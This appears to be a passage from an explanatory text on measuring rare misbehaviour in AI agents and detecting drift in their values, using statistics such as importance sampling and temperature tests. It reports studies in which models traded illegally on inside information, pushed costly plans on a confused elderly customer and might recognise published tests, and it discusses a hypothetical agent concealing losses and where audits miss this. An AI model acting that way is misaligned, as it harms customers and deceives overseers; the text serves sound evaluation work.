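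Forecasts that are too low matter most for safety. The ten-score method underestimated the risk in 34% of the misuse forecasts and 24% of those about unwanted options. An unbiased method would do so half the time, so this one overestimates the risk more often than not. But a forecast slightly below the employer's limit still offers little reassurance if errors by a factor of 50 are typical. The employer could require forecasts to be well below the limit. It could also test more cases, which made the misuse forecasts more accurate.

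All these results depend on test queries and later queries coming from the same distribution. Jones and colleagues drew both from the same generated pool and did not study what happens when the mix of queries changes. In practice, people adapt their requests to a model, and companies find new uses for it. If all the employer's staged losses came from ordinary years, even a forecast that extends to many more cases doesn't cover the year in which the company is close to bankruptcy and the agent has the strongest reason to conceal a loss.

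The number of runs required is another obstacle. When a decision takes many steps, the tester has to sample each case repeatedly. If the decision has a 0.1% probability in a given case, it usually won't appear in 100 runs. Running each of 1,000 cases 1,000 times takes a million runs. The tester can reduce that number by dropping cases that clearly won't make the top ten.

### Importance sampling

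Another way to reduce the number of runs is to sample from an altered copy of the model that produces the behaviour more often, and then correct for the alteration. Statisticians call this *importance sampling*. Angell and colleagues apply it to single queries with the formula

estimated rate = (1/k) × Σ h(xᵢ) × p(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ)

Here k is the number of runs of the altered model and xᵢ is the text from run i. h(xᵢ) is 1 if the text shows the behaviour and 0 if it doesn't. The original model would write that text with probability p(xᵢ), and the altered model with probability q(xᵢ). If the altered model is 200 times as likely as the original to write a certain text, that text turns up 200 times too often, so the formula counts it as 1/200 of an event.

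Suppose the original accounting agent conceals 0.1% of losses and an altered copy conceals 20%. In 1,000 runs, the original would conceal about one loss, and the employer could easily see none or three. The altered copy would conceal about 200. If each of those 200 texts has a weight of 1/200, the weights add up to one, which gives an estimated rate for the original of one in 1,000, or 0.1%. The standard error of this estimate is about 6% of its value, compared with 100% for direct sampling. Real weights vary from text to text, which makes the gain in precision smaller.

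The method works only if the altered model can write every text in which the original would misbehave. Suppose the original agent conceals losses by moving them to another year, while the altered copy nearly always leaves them out. The sample will then contain few texts that move losses, and the estimate will usually be too low. A stronger alteration can make this worse, because it produces more bad texts but fewer that the original would write. Angell and colleagues found that the choice of altered model strongly affected the error, so they used a tenth of the queries to choose its settings before making their estimates.

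They tested five small open models on 313 harmful requests, without any tricks to get round the models' safety training. For comparison, they also sampled each original model 10,000 times per request at temperature 1. Importance sampling matched these results with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and 500 samples were enough to estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000. In tests of flattery and made-up facts, importance sampling was at least as accurate as direct sampling, with the largest gains where the behaviour was rarest.

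A single answer can also miss much of a model's harmful behavior. Under greedy decoding, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B each answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully, and Olmo-3-7B answered 0.3% harmfully. In 10,000 random samples, Llama gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of the requests, Qwen to 64%, and Olmo to 18%. A buyer who compared only the greedy rates would have seen no difference between Llama and Qwen.

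The 74% is a share of requests and doesn't measure how often each one succeeds. A request with a one-in-10,000 chance of a harmful answer has a 63% chance of counting towards it. Rare mistakes by the judge can also inflate the share. If the judge wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000, it would flag at least one answer to 63% of requests even if the model never gave a harmful one. The 18% for Olmo suggests that the judge was more reliable than that, at least on Olmo's answers. The employer should still have someone read the flagged texts, because in importance sampling one misjudged text with a large weight can dominate the estimate.

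The evidence is weaker for the rarest behaviours. The comparison left out requests for which 10,000 direct samples contained no harmful answer, so it doesn't show how accurate the method is for probabilities much below one in 10,000. Some published estimates are far smaller, including one of about five in a trillion, which nobody could check by direct sampling.

Small changes in wording had a large effect. Angell and colleagues had another model reword 309 of the requests 25 times each without changing the meaning. For a request about spreading hostility to foreigners, the estimate for the model Phi-4 was about one in a million with the original wording and 19% with the most harmful rewording.

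A tester can deal with this by estimating the risk of many queries and using all the estimates to forecast the risk of new ones. Angell and colleagues used 30% of the 7,725 rewordings to predict the highest risk among the other 70%, and the predictions were close. If F is the share of queries whose risk is at or below some limit, the chance that at least one of n new queries exceeds it is 1 − Fⁿ. For example, if 99.9% of staged losses fall below the limit, there is a 2% chance that at least one of 20 new losses will exceed it. The researchers apparently split the rewordings at random, so most of the new queries closely resembled tested ones. Entirely new requests would probably be harder to predict.

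The method has two further limits that matter for the accounting agent. It needs the exact probability of each text under both models, so most customers can't use it, and it has been tried only on single answers from models that don't reason first. Angell and colleagues describe how to extend it to reasoning and longer conversations by multiplying the weights of successive texts. If each of ten steps can double or halve a run's weight, the weights of two runs can differ by a factor of about a million, and the result may then depend on a few runs.

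### Rare choices under greedy decoding

If a model decodes greedily, repeating a query gives the same output, so each elicitation probability is 0 or 1. The only randomness is in which inputs the model receives, and the quantity to estimate is the share of possible inputs that trigger the behaviour.

Wu and Hilton studied this with very small language models. They defined eight kinds of random input, such as strings of English words or fragments of computer code, and asked how often a particular rare token would be the model's top choice for the next token. They ran about 4.3 billion random inputs of each kind and found tokens that were the top choice between once in 100,000 and once in a billion inputs. They then tested methods that could run the model only about 65,000 times, so few that random sampling would almost never find a case.

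The most accurate methods used importance sampling on the inputs. They searched for inputs that raised the rare token's score and weighted each one by how likely it was to occur naturally. This search can fail completely if the triggering inputs are too well hidden. For example, it would miss an agent that concealed a loss only when the file contained a certain long password, because no gradual change to the input would lead the search to it.

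Other methods extrapolate from the model's internal numbers without finding a triggering input. The simplest is to record the margin on ordinary inputs and assume it follows a bell curve. Suppose the greedy accounting agent's margin averages −10 with a standard deviation of 2. The threshold at zero is then five standard deviations away, and the agent would conceal about three losses in 10 million. With a standard deviation of 2.5, it would conceal about three in 100,000, a hundred times as many. Wu and Hilton found that this method did barely better than giving the same guess for every token.

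A better version splits the internal state for each input into two parts and pairs every first part with every second part. This turns 65,000 real inputs into about 4.3 billion artificial ones, but it assumes that the parts vary independently. This method performed better than the bell curve but worse than importance sampling.

Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, returned to the same test and pointed out that the earlier comparison had adjusted each method's results using the true probabilities, which nobody would have in practice. Without the adjustment, the input searches often returned exactly zero for the rarest tokens. A zero is especially misleading in a safety test because it looks like proof that the behaviour is impossible.

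Their own method divides a rare event into a series of more likely steps. It starts with many internal states typical of ordinary inputs and keeps those in which the rare token's margin is highest. It then makes varied copies of these and repeats the selection at a higher level until the margin reaches zero. If one state in ten passes at each of six levels, the estimate is one in a million. The method's weakness is that some final states may not correspond to any text a person could type.

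When errors in both directions counted about equally, the new method beat the pairing method on two of the three models and tied on the third. But the pairing method did better when underestimates counted much more heavily, because it tends to overestimate. An employer deciding whether an agent may write to the bank unsupervised might reasonably prefer the pairing method.

Neither study shows that such estimates would work for the accounting agent. Their models had one to four layers, their inputs were strings of unrelated tokens, and the behaviour they studied was a single next token. Parulekar and Liu describe their estimates as diagnostic evidence, not a guarantee.

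### From more queries to later months

The forecasts above extend to more queries, but they assume that the model stays the same. A forecast for the riskiest of 100,000 losses describes what today's agent would do if it met all of them today. If the agent's margin rises by 0.1 logits a week, even a forecast that was exactly right when the employer made it will be out of date within months.

Jones and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that their method extends naturally to monitoring. The highest elicitation probability seen so far would show how close a model is to some unwanted behaviour, and updated forecasts would show how much longer a company could keep using the model at low risk. Forecasting drift requires repeating the measurement at intervals to see how the results change.

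Running staged cases many times could give early warning even for decisions that the agent almost never gets wrong. Suppose the agent conceals the riskiest staged loss in 1% of runs and a typical one in 0.001%, a gap of 6.9 logits. If drift raises both by 0.1 logits a week, the riskiest case reaches any given rate 69 weeks before the typical one. After 23 weeks, the rate in the riskiest case is 9%, so 300 runs would show about 27 concealed losses, up from 3 at the start. The rate in the typical case has risen only to 0.01%, and 300 runs would almost certainly show none.

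This advantage depends on drift affecting both cases. An agent could become less willing to disclose losses on foreign contracts while treating all other contracts as before, and the riskiest case in the employer's set might not involve a foreign contract. The employer should therefore track the few riskiest cases of each important kind.

When the employer chooses those ten cases from 1,000 with 100 runs each, some will make the top ten only because their rates were high by chance that month. Their rates will tend to fall when the employer tests them again, and the agent will seem to have improved. The employer can avoid this by choosing the cases from one set of runs and measuring the baseline with another.

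The forecasts are noisy, so a rise from 0.1% to 1% between two months could be an error in either forecast. Using the same staged losses each month removes the noise that comes from choosing different cases. Some new losses should still go into a separate set every month, because the company's business changes and an old set gradually stops resembling the decisions the agent faces.

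## Judging agents that almost always make the same choice

Repeating a decision thousands of times reveals little about an agent if every run ends the same way. A low temperature can cause this, because the rate at which the agent picks an option then rises from 10% to 90% over a small change in the margin. At a temperature of zero, the rate jumps from 0% to 100%.

An agent can look just as fixed at temperature 1. If training has left "report" 15 logits ahead of "hide", the accounting agent hides about three errors in ten million. An auditor who runs 1,000 trials a week would wait more than sixty years, on average, to see it hide one.

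A large lead alone does not shorten the warning. If the lead of "report" shrinks by 0.1 logits a week, the rate of unreported errors takes 46 weeks to go from 1% to 50%, whether the lead started at 7 logits or 15. With the larger lead, the climb just begins later. The warning is shorter if training has widened all the gaps between scores, because this acts like a lower temperature, and the same drift then changes the lead by more logits each week. At release, both kinds of agent report every error in every test, so those tests can't distinguish them.

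Many systems also discard unlikely tokens before they sample. *Nucleus sampling* with a limit of 0.9 keeps only the most probable tokens, stopping once their probabilities total at least 90%. As long as "report" has at least 90%, the program never picks "hide". In the running example at temperature 1, the auditor would see no hidden errors for 47 weeks and then a rate of about 10%, only 22 weeks before the agent hides half of all errors. Without the limit, an alarm set at 1% would give 46 weeks' warning. Auditors should therefore ask about this setting as well as the temperature.

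### How training narrows a model's output

Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025), in *LLM Probability Concentration*, measured a model's *branching factor*, the number of next tokens it is effectively choosing between. The branching factor is e raised to the power of the average entropy per token, where entropy is a standard measure of uncertainty. A model that always chose evenly among four tokens would have a branching factor of 4, and one with no uncertainty would have a factor of 1.

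The study compared *base models*, which have learned only to predict text, with *aligned models*, which developers have trained further to follow instructions and suit people's preferences. The aligned models usually had a branching factor two to five times lower. At the start of an answer, it could be 1.2, compared with 12 for a base model. For a single choice between two options, a branching factor of 1.2 corresponds to a split of about 95.5% to 4.5%, and 1.01 to a split of about 99.87% to 0.13%.

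However, the branching factor measures variation in tokens, and a decision can be more or less certain than the wording around it. A factor of 1.2 over 100 tokens is equivalent to about 80 million equally likely memos, but the accounting agent might report the error in all of them.

Models differ in which stage of training narrows their output most. Yang and colleagues measured the branching factor on story writing for OLMo-2, whose developer publishes intermediate copies. In the 7-billion-parameter version, fine-tuning on example answers reduced it by 42% and preference optimisation reduced it by 21%. In the 13-billion-parameter version, the reductions were 15% and 26%.

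Narrowing can mislead an auditor. Suppose an update doubles every gap between the agent's scores. If "report" led "hide" by 3 logits, it now leads by 6, and at temperature 1 the rate of hidden errors falls from 4.7% to 0.25%. The auditor would record an improvement, although the agent still ranks its options in the same order.

Yang and colleagues also tested the practical effect of the narrowing on exam questions in science and mathematics. Moving from a temperature of 0.6 and a nucleus limit of 0.9 to a temperature of 1 and no limit reduced accuracy by 19% of its original value for the base model Llama-3-70B and by 3% for its aligned version. They conclude that such settings typically change aligned models' results by less than 10%. But one of their aligned models, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, lost almost 20%, so the conclusion is safer for large models than for small ones.

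Unexpected input brought some of the variety back. In one experiment, a model received a task, a partial plan and then a message about what had happened. Its branching factor was higher when the message described an event that upset the plan than when events went as expected, though the effect was smaller in heavily aligned models. An accounting agent that seems to treat routine invoices the same way every time may therefore be less predictable when a bank calls in a loan. Most of the experiments used Llama-2 and Llama-3 models, so the exact figures may not hold for current systems.

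### A hundred identical answers

In *Auditing LLM-Governed Social Robots with Culture-Specific Moral Gradients*, Ng and Kasneci (2026) tested whether models make the same decision each time they get the same prompt. They asked four models to play a robot that has to choose whom to help first, for example three people with dementia or one, a child or a grandparent, or a chief executive or a homeless patient. They combined nine dilemmas with four countries, each in its own language, and four styles of prompt, which gave 144 prompts for each model and 576 combinations of model and prompt. They ran each combination 100 times at temperature 0.7. In 302 combinations (52%), all 100 answers were the same.

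The share of uniform cells ranged from 33% for Mistral Large to 64% for GPT-4o. Across dilemmas, it was 70% when the choice was between a larger and a smaller group and 40% when it was between a younger and an older person. The style of prompt made an even larger difference. When the prompt named the country and asked for a decision, 67% of cells were uniform. Adding an instruction to reason step by step lowered this to 27%, and also adding examples of what people in that country tend to prefer raised it to 57%.

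Yang and colleagues found that models trained to reason at length were more predictable from token to token. Because reasoning can make wording more predictable in one setting and decisions less predictable in another, an auditor should test an agent with the same amount of reasoning it uses in deployment.

Ng and Kasneci always listed the larger group, the younger person or the person of higher status as option A, so a tendency to pick the first option could have inflated the number of cells in which the model always made the same choice. That tendency can't explain all 302 of these cells, because in 64 of them the model always chose option B. Ng and Kasneci ran the tests in April 2025, so newer models may behave differently.

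A hundred identical answers are weaker evidence of certainty than they seem. By the rule of three, they are compatible with the agent giving the other answer up to about 3% of the time. An agent that gives the other answer 1% of the time still has a 37% chance of giving the same answer all hundred times. At temperature 0.7, that 1% rate corresponds to a lead of only 3.2 logits for the usual answer. The same hundred answers could therefore come from an agent about 3 logits from its threshold or from one 30 logits away.

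The 302 uniform cells were selected for having no exceptions, so it would be wrong to pool their 30,200 answers and apply the rule of three to get a bound of 0.01%. A fresh set of 100 runs in each cell would avoid this problem. If those runs also produced no exceptions, they would bound the average exception rate across these cells at 0.01%.

Models were much less certain in other measurements. In *Do large language models rank moral values?*, Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026) gave five models pairs of wrongdoings, such as a betrayal and an act of cruelty, and asked which was worse. They read the probability of each answer from the model's first token. A set of comparisons passed their strictest test if the model favoured one side with a probability of at least 90% in every pair and its choices fitted a single ranking. Only 8 of 60 sets passed, and 6 of those came from GPT-5.2.

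That test is strict, because each set compared seven moral principles in 21 pairs, and a single close call made the whole set fail. The 52 sets that failed may therefore still contain many choices that were almost certain. The models also answered without reasoning first. Still, the results make it hard to describe a model as deterministic in general. Whether a model almost always makes the same choice depends on the situation, so an auditor has to establish this separately for each kind of decision.

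### Stable answers and unstable cases

Lee (2026), in *Measuring the Authority Stack of AI Systems*, tested eight models at temperature zero. Each had to choose between two values, such as security and independence, in a setting such as medicine or defence. When Lee repeated some of the questions three to four weeks later, between 91.7% and 98.6% of each model's answers were the same. Server noise or an unannounced update could have caused the changes, and the retest doesn't distinguish between the two.

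Lee also posed each choice in five versions. The setting, stakes and deadline stayed the same, but the model wrote a new story for each version. In 31% to 43% of these sets, at least one of the five answers differed from the others. The stories could differ in substance as well as wording, so this doesn't test phrasing alone. With two options and five answers, at least three answers must agree, so Lee's report that they did in every set adds no evidence of consistency.

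Lee concludes that the instability comes mainly from how the dilemma is told. A rough calculation supports this. If the changes seen on retest were random and equally likely in every case, the model would choose both ways in only about 4% to 20% of the sets of five versions. An auditor who repeatedly gave such a model a single version of a case would almost always see the same choice, but would often see both choices after writing five versions.

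### What happens when the temperature changes

If an agent seems to make the same choice every time at a low temperature, researchers can raise the temperature to see whether the choice varies. Libert and colleagues did this with a published scenario in which a share-trading agent can illegally use inside information. They raised the temperature from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1 and ran each model 300 times at each temperature.

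DeepSeek V3.1 traded illegally in 5.3% of runs at temperature zero and in 53.3% at 0.6. Its rate fell at higher temperatures. Qwen3 235B's rate rose from 1.7% at zero to about 30% at 0.7 and above. Mistral Small 3.2's rate stayed between 59% and 76%, declining slightly as the temperature rose. Claude 4 Sonnet, GPT-5 and GPT-OSS 120B refused at every temperature.

These curves do not fit the two-option rule. For a fixed margin, the rate should be 0% or 100% at temperature zero and move steadily toward 50% as the temperature rises, without crossing it. None of the three models that broke the law was at 0% or 100% at temperature zero. DeepSeek's rate rose above 50% and then fell. The crossing could be chance, since the 95% interval for 53.3% of 300 runs reaches down to about 48%, but under the rule, a rate that starts below 50% should not fall as the temperature rises.

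The fit is also poor for Qwen3. A margin that gives a rate of 30% at temperature 0.7 should give 12% at 0.3 and 36% at 1. In the experiment, more than half of the rise had happened by 0.3, so the rate there was at least 16%, and it then levelled off at about 30%.

One likely reason is that these agents write a passage of text before they act. The temperature affects every token in that passage, so it changes both the reasoning and the decision. Software noise also remains at temperature zero. When Libert and colleagues repeated a batch of 300 runs six times, the rate varied by 3 to 10 percentage points, and lowering the temperature didn't reduce this. Chance could easily produce differences of that size if every run is a random draw, but a fully deterministic agent would have shown none.

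The two-option rule is therefore a guide to the shape of a transition, but it does not reliably convert a rate at one temperature into a rate at another. A company that tested DeepSeek V3.1 at temperature zero, to make the results repeatable, and then used it at 0.6 would have underestimated the model's rate of illegal trading by a factor of ten. The baseline has to come from tests at the temperature the agent runs at.

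Libert and colleagues also gave the three models that always refused altered versions of the scenario, changing details such as the names, the tools and the wording. None of the three traded illegally in any of 27,000 runs. The models may firmly reject insider trading, or they may have learned to recognise this published test. We can't tell which from these runs, because every version kept the structure of the original. If the models did recognise the test, they might behave quite differently in an unpublished insider trading scenario.

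### Rising stakes and changing words

Libert and colleagues wrote three new scenarios for their main experiment, partly to avoid this problem. In one, a support agent may recommend a more expensive plan to a confused elderly customer who had earlier declined an upgrade because of its cost. The researchers raised the price in five steps, from a trivial fee to half of the customer's monthly pension. They wrote five paraphrases of each step and ran each version 100 times at temperature 0.7.

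Claude Sonnet 4.6 recommended the plan in 96% of runs at the lowest price and in 2% at the highest. The experiment varied the price while keeping the model fixed, so it doesn't measure drift. But it shows that an agent can be nearly certain at both ends of a scale and reverse its choice somewhere in between. The two rates differ by 7.1 in log-odds, which at temperature 0.7 corresponds to a change of about 5 logits over four price steps.

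To test an agent that seems to always make the same choice, the employer could raise the overcharge in steps, from a few dollars to an amount that would bankrupt the company, and look for the point where the accounting agent begins to hide it. If the agent never hides the overcharge, its margin is probably large over the whole range. If it begins to do so at an amount just above those it meets at work, a small shift in its values could reverse its everyday choices.

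The 96% and 2% figures are averages over five paraphrases, which can hide sharp reversals. In one case, changing only the wording moved Claude Sonnet 4.6's rate by 99 percentage points at the same stakes. Eight of the nine models had a gap of more than 50 points between wordings in at least one scenario. Suppose an agent always recommends the plan below a certain price and never at or above it, but the price at which it switches depends on the wording, with five paraphrases switching at steps 2, 3, 3, 4 and 5. Averaged over the paraphrases, its rate at the five steps is 100%, 80%, 40%, 20% and 0%. The average declines gradually even though the rate for each wording is always either 100% or 0%.

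Averaging can also produce a ranking that appears in no individual test. Wasson and colleagues found that only 36 of their 60 sets fitted even a loose ranking of moral principles, but averaging each model's answers gave a clear ranking for four of the five models. For three of them, GPT-5.2, DeepSeek and Grok, that ranking matched none of the individual sets. An auditor should therefore keep the result for each wording as well as the average, because a rate of 20% can mean that the agent makes the new choice a fifth of the time under every wording, or that it always makes it under one wording in five and never under the others.

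Rates didn't always move in one direction either. GPT-5.4 recommended the expensive plan less and less often up to the fourth price step, then more often at the fifth. But in 22 of the 27 combinations of model and scenario, the rate moved almost entirely in one direction or hardly at all.

In another scenario, a customer asks a financial company's agent what it does with personal data, and the agent can either answer or send a link to the privacy policy. Six of the nine models chose almost at random, picking each option about half the time. Claude Sonnet 4.6 nearly always answered, even when the legal team had warned that the internal documents contained errors and the customer had asked for the link. Consistency therefore doesn't show that an agent is choosing well, and the agent may keep making the same choice after the facts have changed.

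### When variety comes from the situations

Differences between situations are also the best defence of the claim that sampling gives warning. Even a greedy agent faces different decisions from day to day. An overcharge may be large or small, and the customer may be a friend of the owner or someone threatening to sue. If the margin between the agent's options varies from case to case, a steady shift in values reverses its choice in some cases long before others. A count across cases would then show a gradual trend, even though the choice in each case flips all at once.

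Suppose each case has a flip point, the size of the shift at which a greedy agent starts to hide the error, and that the flip points follow a bell curve with an average of 5 logits. After a shift of s, the cases that have flipped are those with flip points below s. The table gives their share of all cases for two values of the standard deviation.

| Shift in values | Cases flipped, standard deviation of 2 logits | Cases flipped, standard deviation of 0.5 logits |
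|---|---|---|
| 0 logits | 0.6% | practically none |
| 2 logits | 7% | about one in a billion |
| 3 logits | 16% | 0.003% |
| 4 logits | 31% | 2.3% |
| 5 logits | 50% | 50% |

With a standard deviation of 2, the trend is as easy to see as in an agent that samples. If values shift by 0.1 logits a week, the share of flipped cases passes 1% in week 4 and reaches 50% in week 50. With a standard deviation of 0.5, the share doesn't pass 1% until week 39, only about 11 weeks before it reaches 50%.

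This works for the same reason sampling does, except that differences between cases replace the random noise. A standard deviation of 2 logits between cases spreads the transition about as much as a temperature of 1.1, and a standard deviation of 0.5 logits spreads it about as much as a temperature of 0.28.

The evidence suggests that real cases vary. In Lee's experiment at temperature zero, between 31% and 43% of the sets of five contained both answers, depending on the model. Libert and colleagues found that Llama 3.3 traded illegally 0% of the time with some company names and 88.7% of the time in other versions of the scenario. Neither study measured the spread in logits, which could be much narrower for routine invoices than for moral dilemmas.

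An auditor of a near-greedy agent should run many different cases once each, because repeating a case adds almost no information. With a standard deviation of 2 logits across cases, about 6 of 1,000 cases would show a hidden error at release, and about 67 would after a shift of 2 logits.

A greedy agent also hides every error of the kinds that have flipped and no others, whereas an agent that samples spreads its hidden errors over all customers. If the flipped kinds affect small foreign customers, those customers lose money every time, even though the overall rate of hidden errors still looks low. The auditor should read the first few flipped cases closely, because they may show which kind of case is changing.

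The argument depends on the assumptions that drift moves all cases by about the same amount and that the auditor's cases resemble the real ones, and either could be false. The argument also applies only to decisions that come in many varieties.

### Decisions faced once

An average across cases is a poor guide to one particular case. Suppose the accounting agent will have to decide, once, whether to tell a regulator about fraud by the chief executive. Pressure from the top gives this decision a flip point of 2 logits, while the flip points for ordinary overcharges average 5 logits with a standard deviation of 2. After a shift of 2 logits, the monitor shows that the agent hides 7% of ordinary errors. The agent is already at the point where it would conceal the fraud, but the employer might conclude from the monitor that it is still 93% likely to report it.

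In that example, the monitor shows a rise from 0.6% to 7%, which ought to prompt an investigation. But if the flip points of ordinary overcharges have a standard deviation of only 0.5, the monitor shows nothing when the agent becomes willing to conceal the fraud. A gradual trend in routine cases gives warning about an exceptional one only if some of the routine cases flip first.

Staging the exceptional decision would help, but the result from a single version could easily mislead because wording can matter so much. The employer should stage many versions, with different documents and different people applying the pressure, and count how many the agent gets wrong.

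### Many copies and one event

Companies may run thousands of copies of the same model, and one event can present all of them with the same decision. For example, a fault in a popular billing program might overcharge one customer at each of 10,000 companies on the same day. At each company, a copy of the same accounting agent would have to decide whether to report the error.

If 10,000 copies sample independently and each hides 1% of such errors, about 100 of them will hide this one, and almost certainly between 60 and 140. If the copies are instead greedy, receive nearly identical documents, and would hide the error in 1% of such events, there is a 99% chance that none of them hides it and a 1% chance that all 10,000 do. The average is 100 in both cases, so a monitor's record of a 1% rate over many past events isn't enough to distinguish them.

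Most real groups of copies probably fall somewhere in between, because their instructions and stored notes differ. If each pair of choices has a correlation of ρ, n choices carry about as much information as n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent ones. With 10,000 copies and a correlation of only 0.1, that is about ten. The provider could therefore have 10,000 decisions on record and still know little about how the copies will act in the next shared event.

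If all the copies would make the same choice, a person can learn what the rest are about to do by checking only the first few decisions. The provider could let 20 copies act, then hold the others back for an hour while someone reviews what those 20 did. This works only if the decisions can wait and the provider recognises that the copies are facing the same event.

### Majority votes

Developers sometimes run a model several times on the same question and take the most common answer. Yang and colleagues found that this made exam results steadier in all six models they tested. For an agent whose values are shifting, this voting also makes the transition steeper.

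Suppose nine independent runs of the accounting agent vote on whether to report each error. If each run has a 10% chance of voting to hide the error, the majority hides it in only 0.09% of cases. At 30%, the majority hides it in 10% of cases, and at 70%, in 90%. While the individual rate is low, doubling it multiplies the majority's rate by nearly 32, because at least five of the nine runs have to vote to hide the error.

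In the running example at temperature 1, a single run reaches a rate of 1% in week 23, while the vote doesn't reach it until week 53. Both reach 50% in week 69. With the vote, an auditor who sees only the final decisions and raises the alarm at 1% therefore has 16 weeks before the rate reaches 50%, instead of 46. But the vote also prevents almost all of the hidden errors during the first year, so the employer may well want to keep it.

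The employer can have both advantages by storing the individual votes. Nine votes on each of 1,000 errors give 9,000 readings, and the employer can see votes for hiding errors rise while nearly all final decisions are still honest. But if the nine runs are greedy and see the same documents, they will nearly always agree. The vote then prevents very little, and the employer learns hardly more from the stored votes than from a single run.

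### Looking for the margin behind a fixed choice

An auditor can sometimes reveal a hidden margin by testing a copy of the agent at a higher temperature than it uses at work. The greedy agent whose lead of six logits for "report" shrinks by half a logit a month never hides an error at work during its first year. At temperature 2, however, the two-option rule predicts that it would hide errors in 4.7% of runs at release, 7.6% after two months and 12% after four. In 1,000 runs each time, the auditor would count about 47 hidden errors, then 76, then 119.

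The results of Libert and colleagues show why such a test can't be relied on to give the right rate, and it revealed nothing about three of their models at any temperature up to 1. *First Things First* (2026) also reports that one model's refusals and errors stayed largely the same between temperature 0 and higher settings. Raising the temperature further can make the answers unusable. In a simulated shopping study, *From Model Choice to Model Belief* (2025) describes a model whose answers became erratic and nonsensical above 1.8. A rising trend in a high-temperature test is therefore worth investigating, but a flat trend is only weak evidence that the model's values aren't shifting.

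Reading the probabilities directly avoids the problem of incoherent text and needs far fewer runs. In the same shopping study, both methods gave almost the same average at temperature 1, but the sampled choices varied much more. *Moral Susceptibility and Robustness under Persona Role-Play in Large Language Models* (2025) used token scores to calculate how models' moral answers would vary with temperature. For the smaller models, the calculation agreed well with 50 repeated samples at each of three temperatures. So the softmax formula can work when the answer comes directly from scores that the auditor can read.

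That would be the best warning available for the greedy accounting agent. The lead would fall from 6 at release to 5.5 after one month and 5 after two, ten months before the scores drew level. But the auditor needs access to the scores, which many providers don't give. The scores are also harder to interpret if the agent reasons before it decides. Those taken before the reasoning may not match the eventual decision, and once the reasoning is done, they mostly confirm a decision already made.
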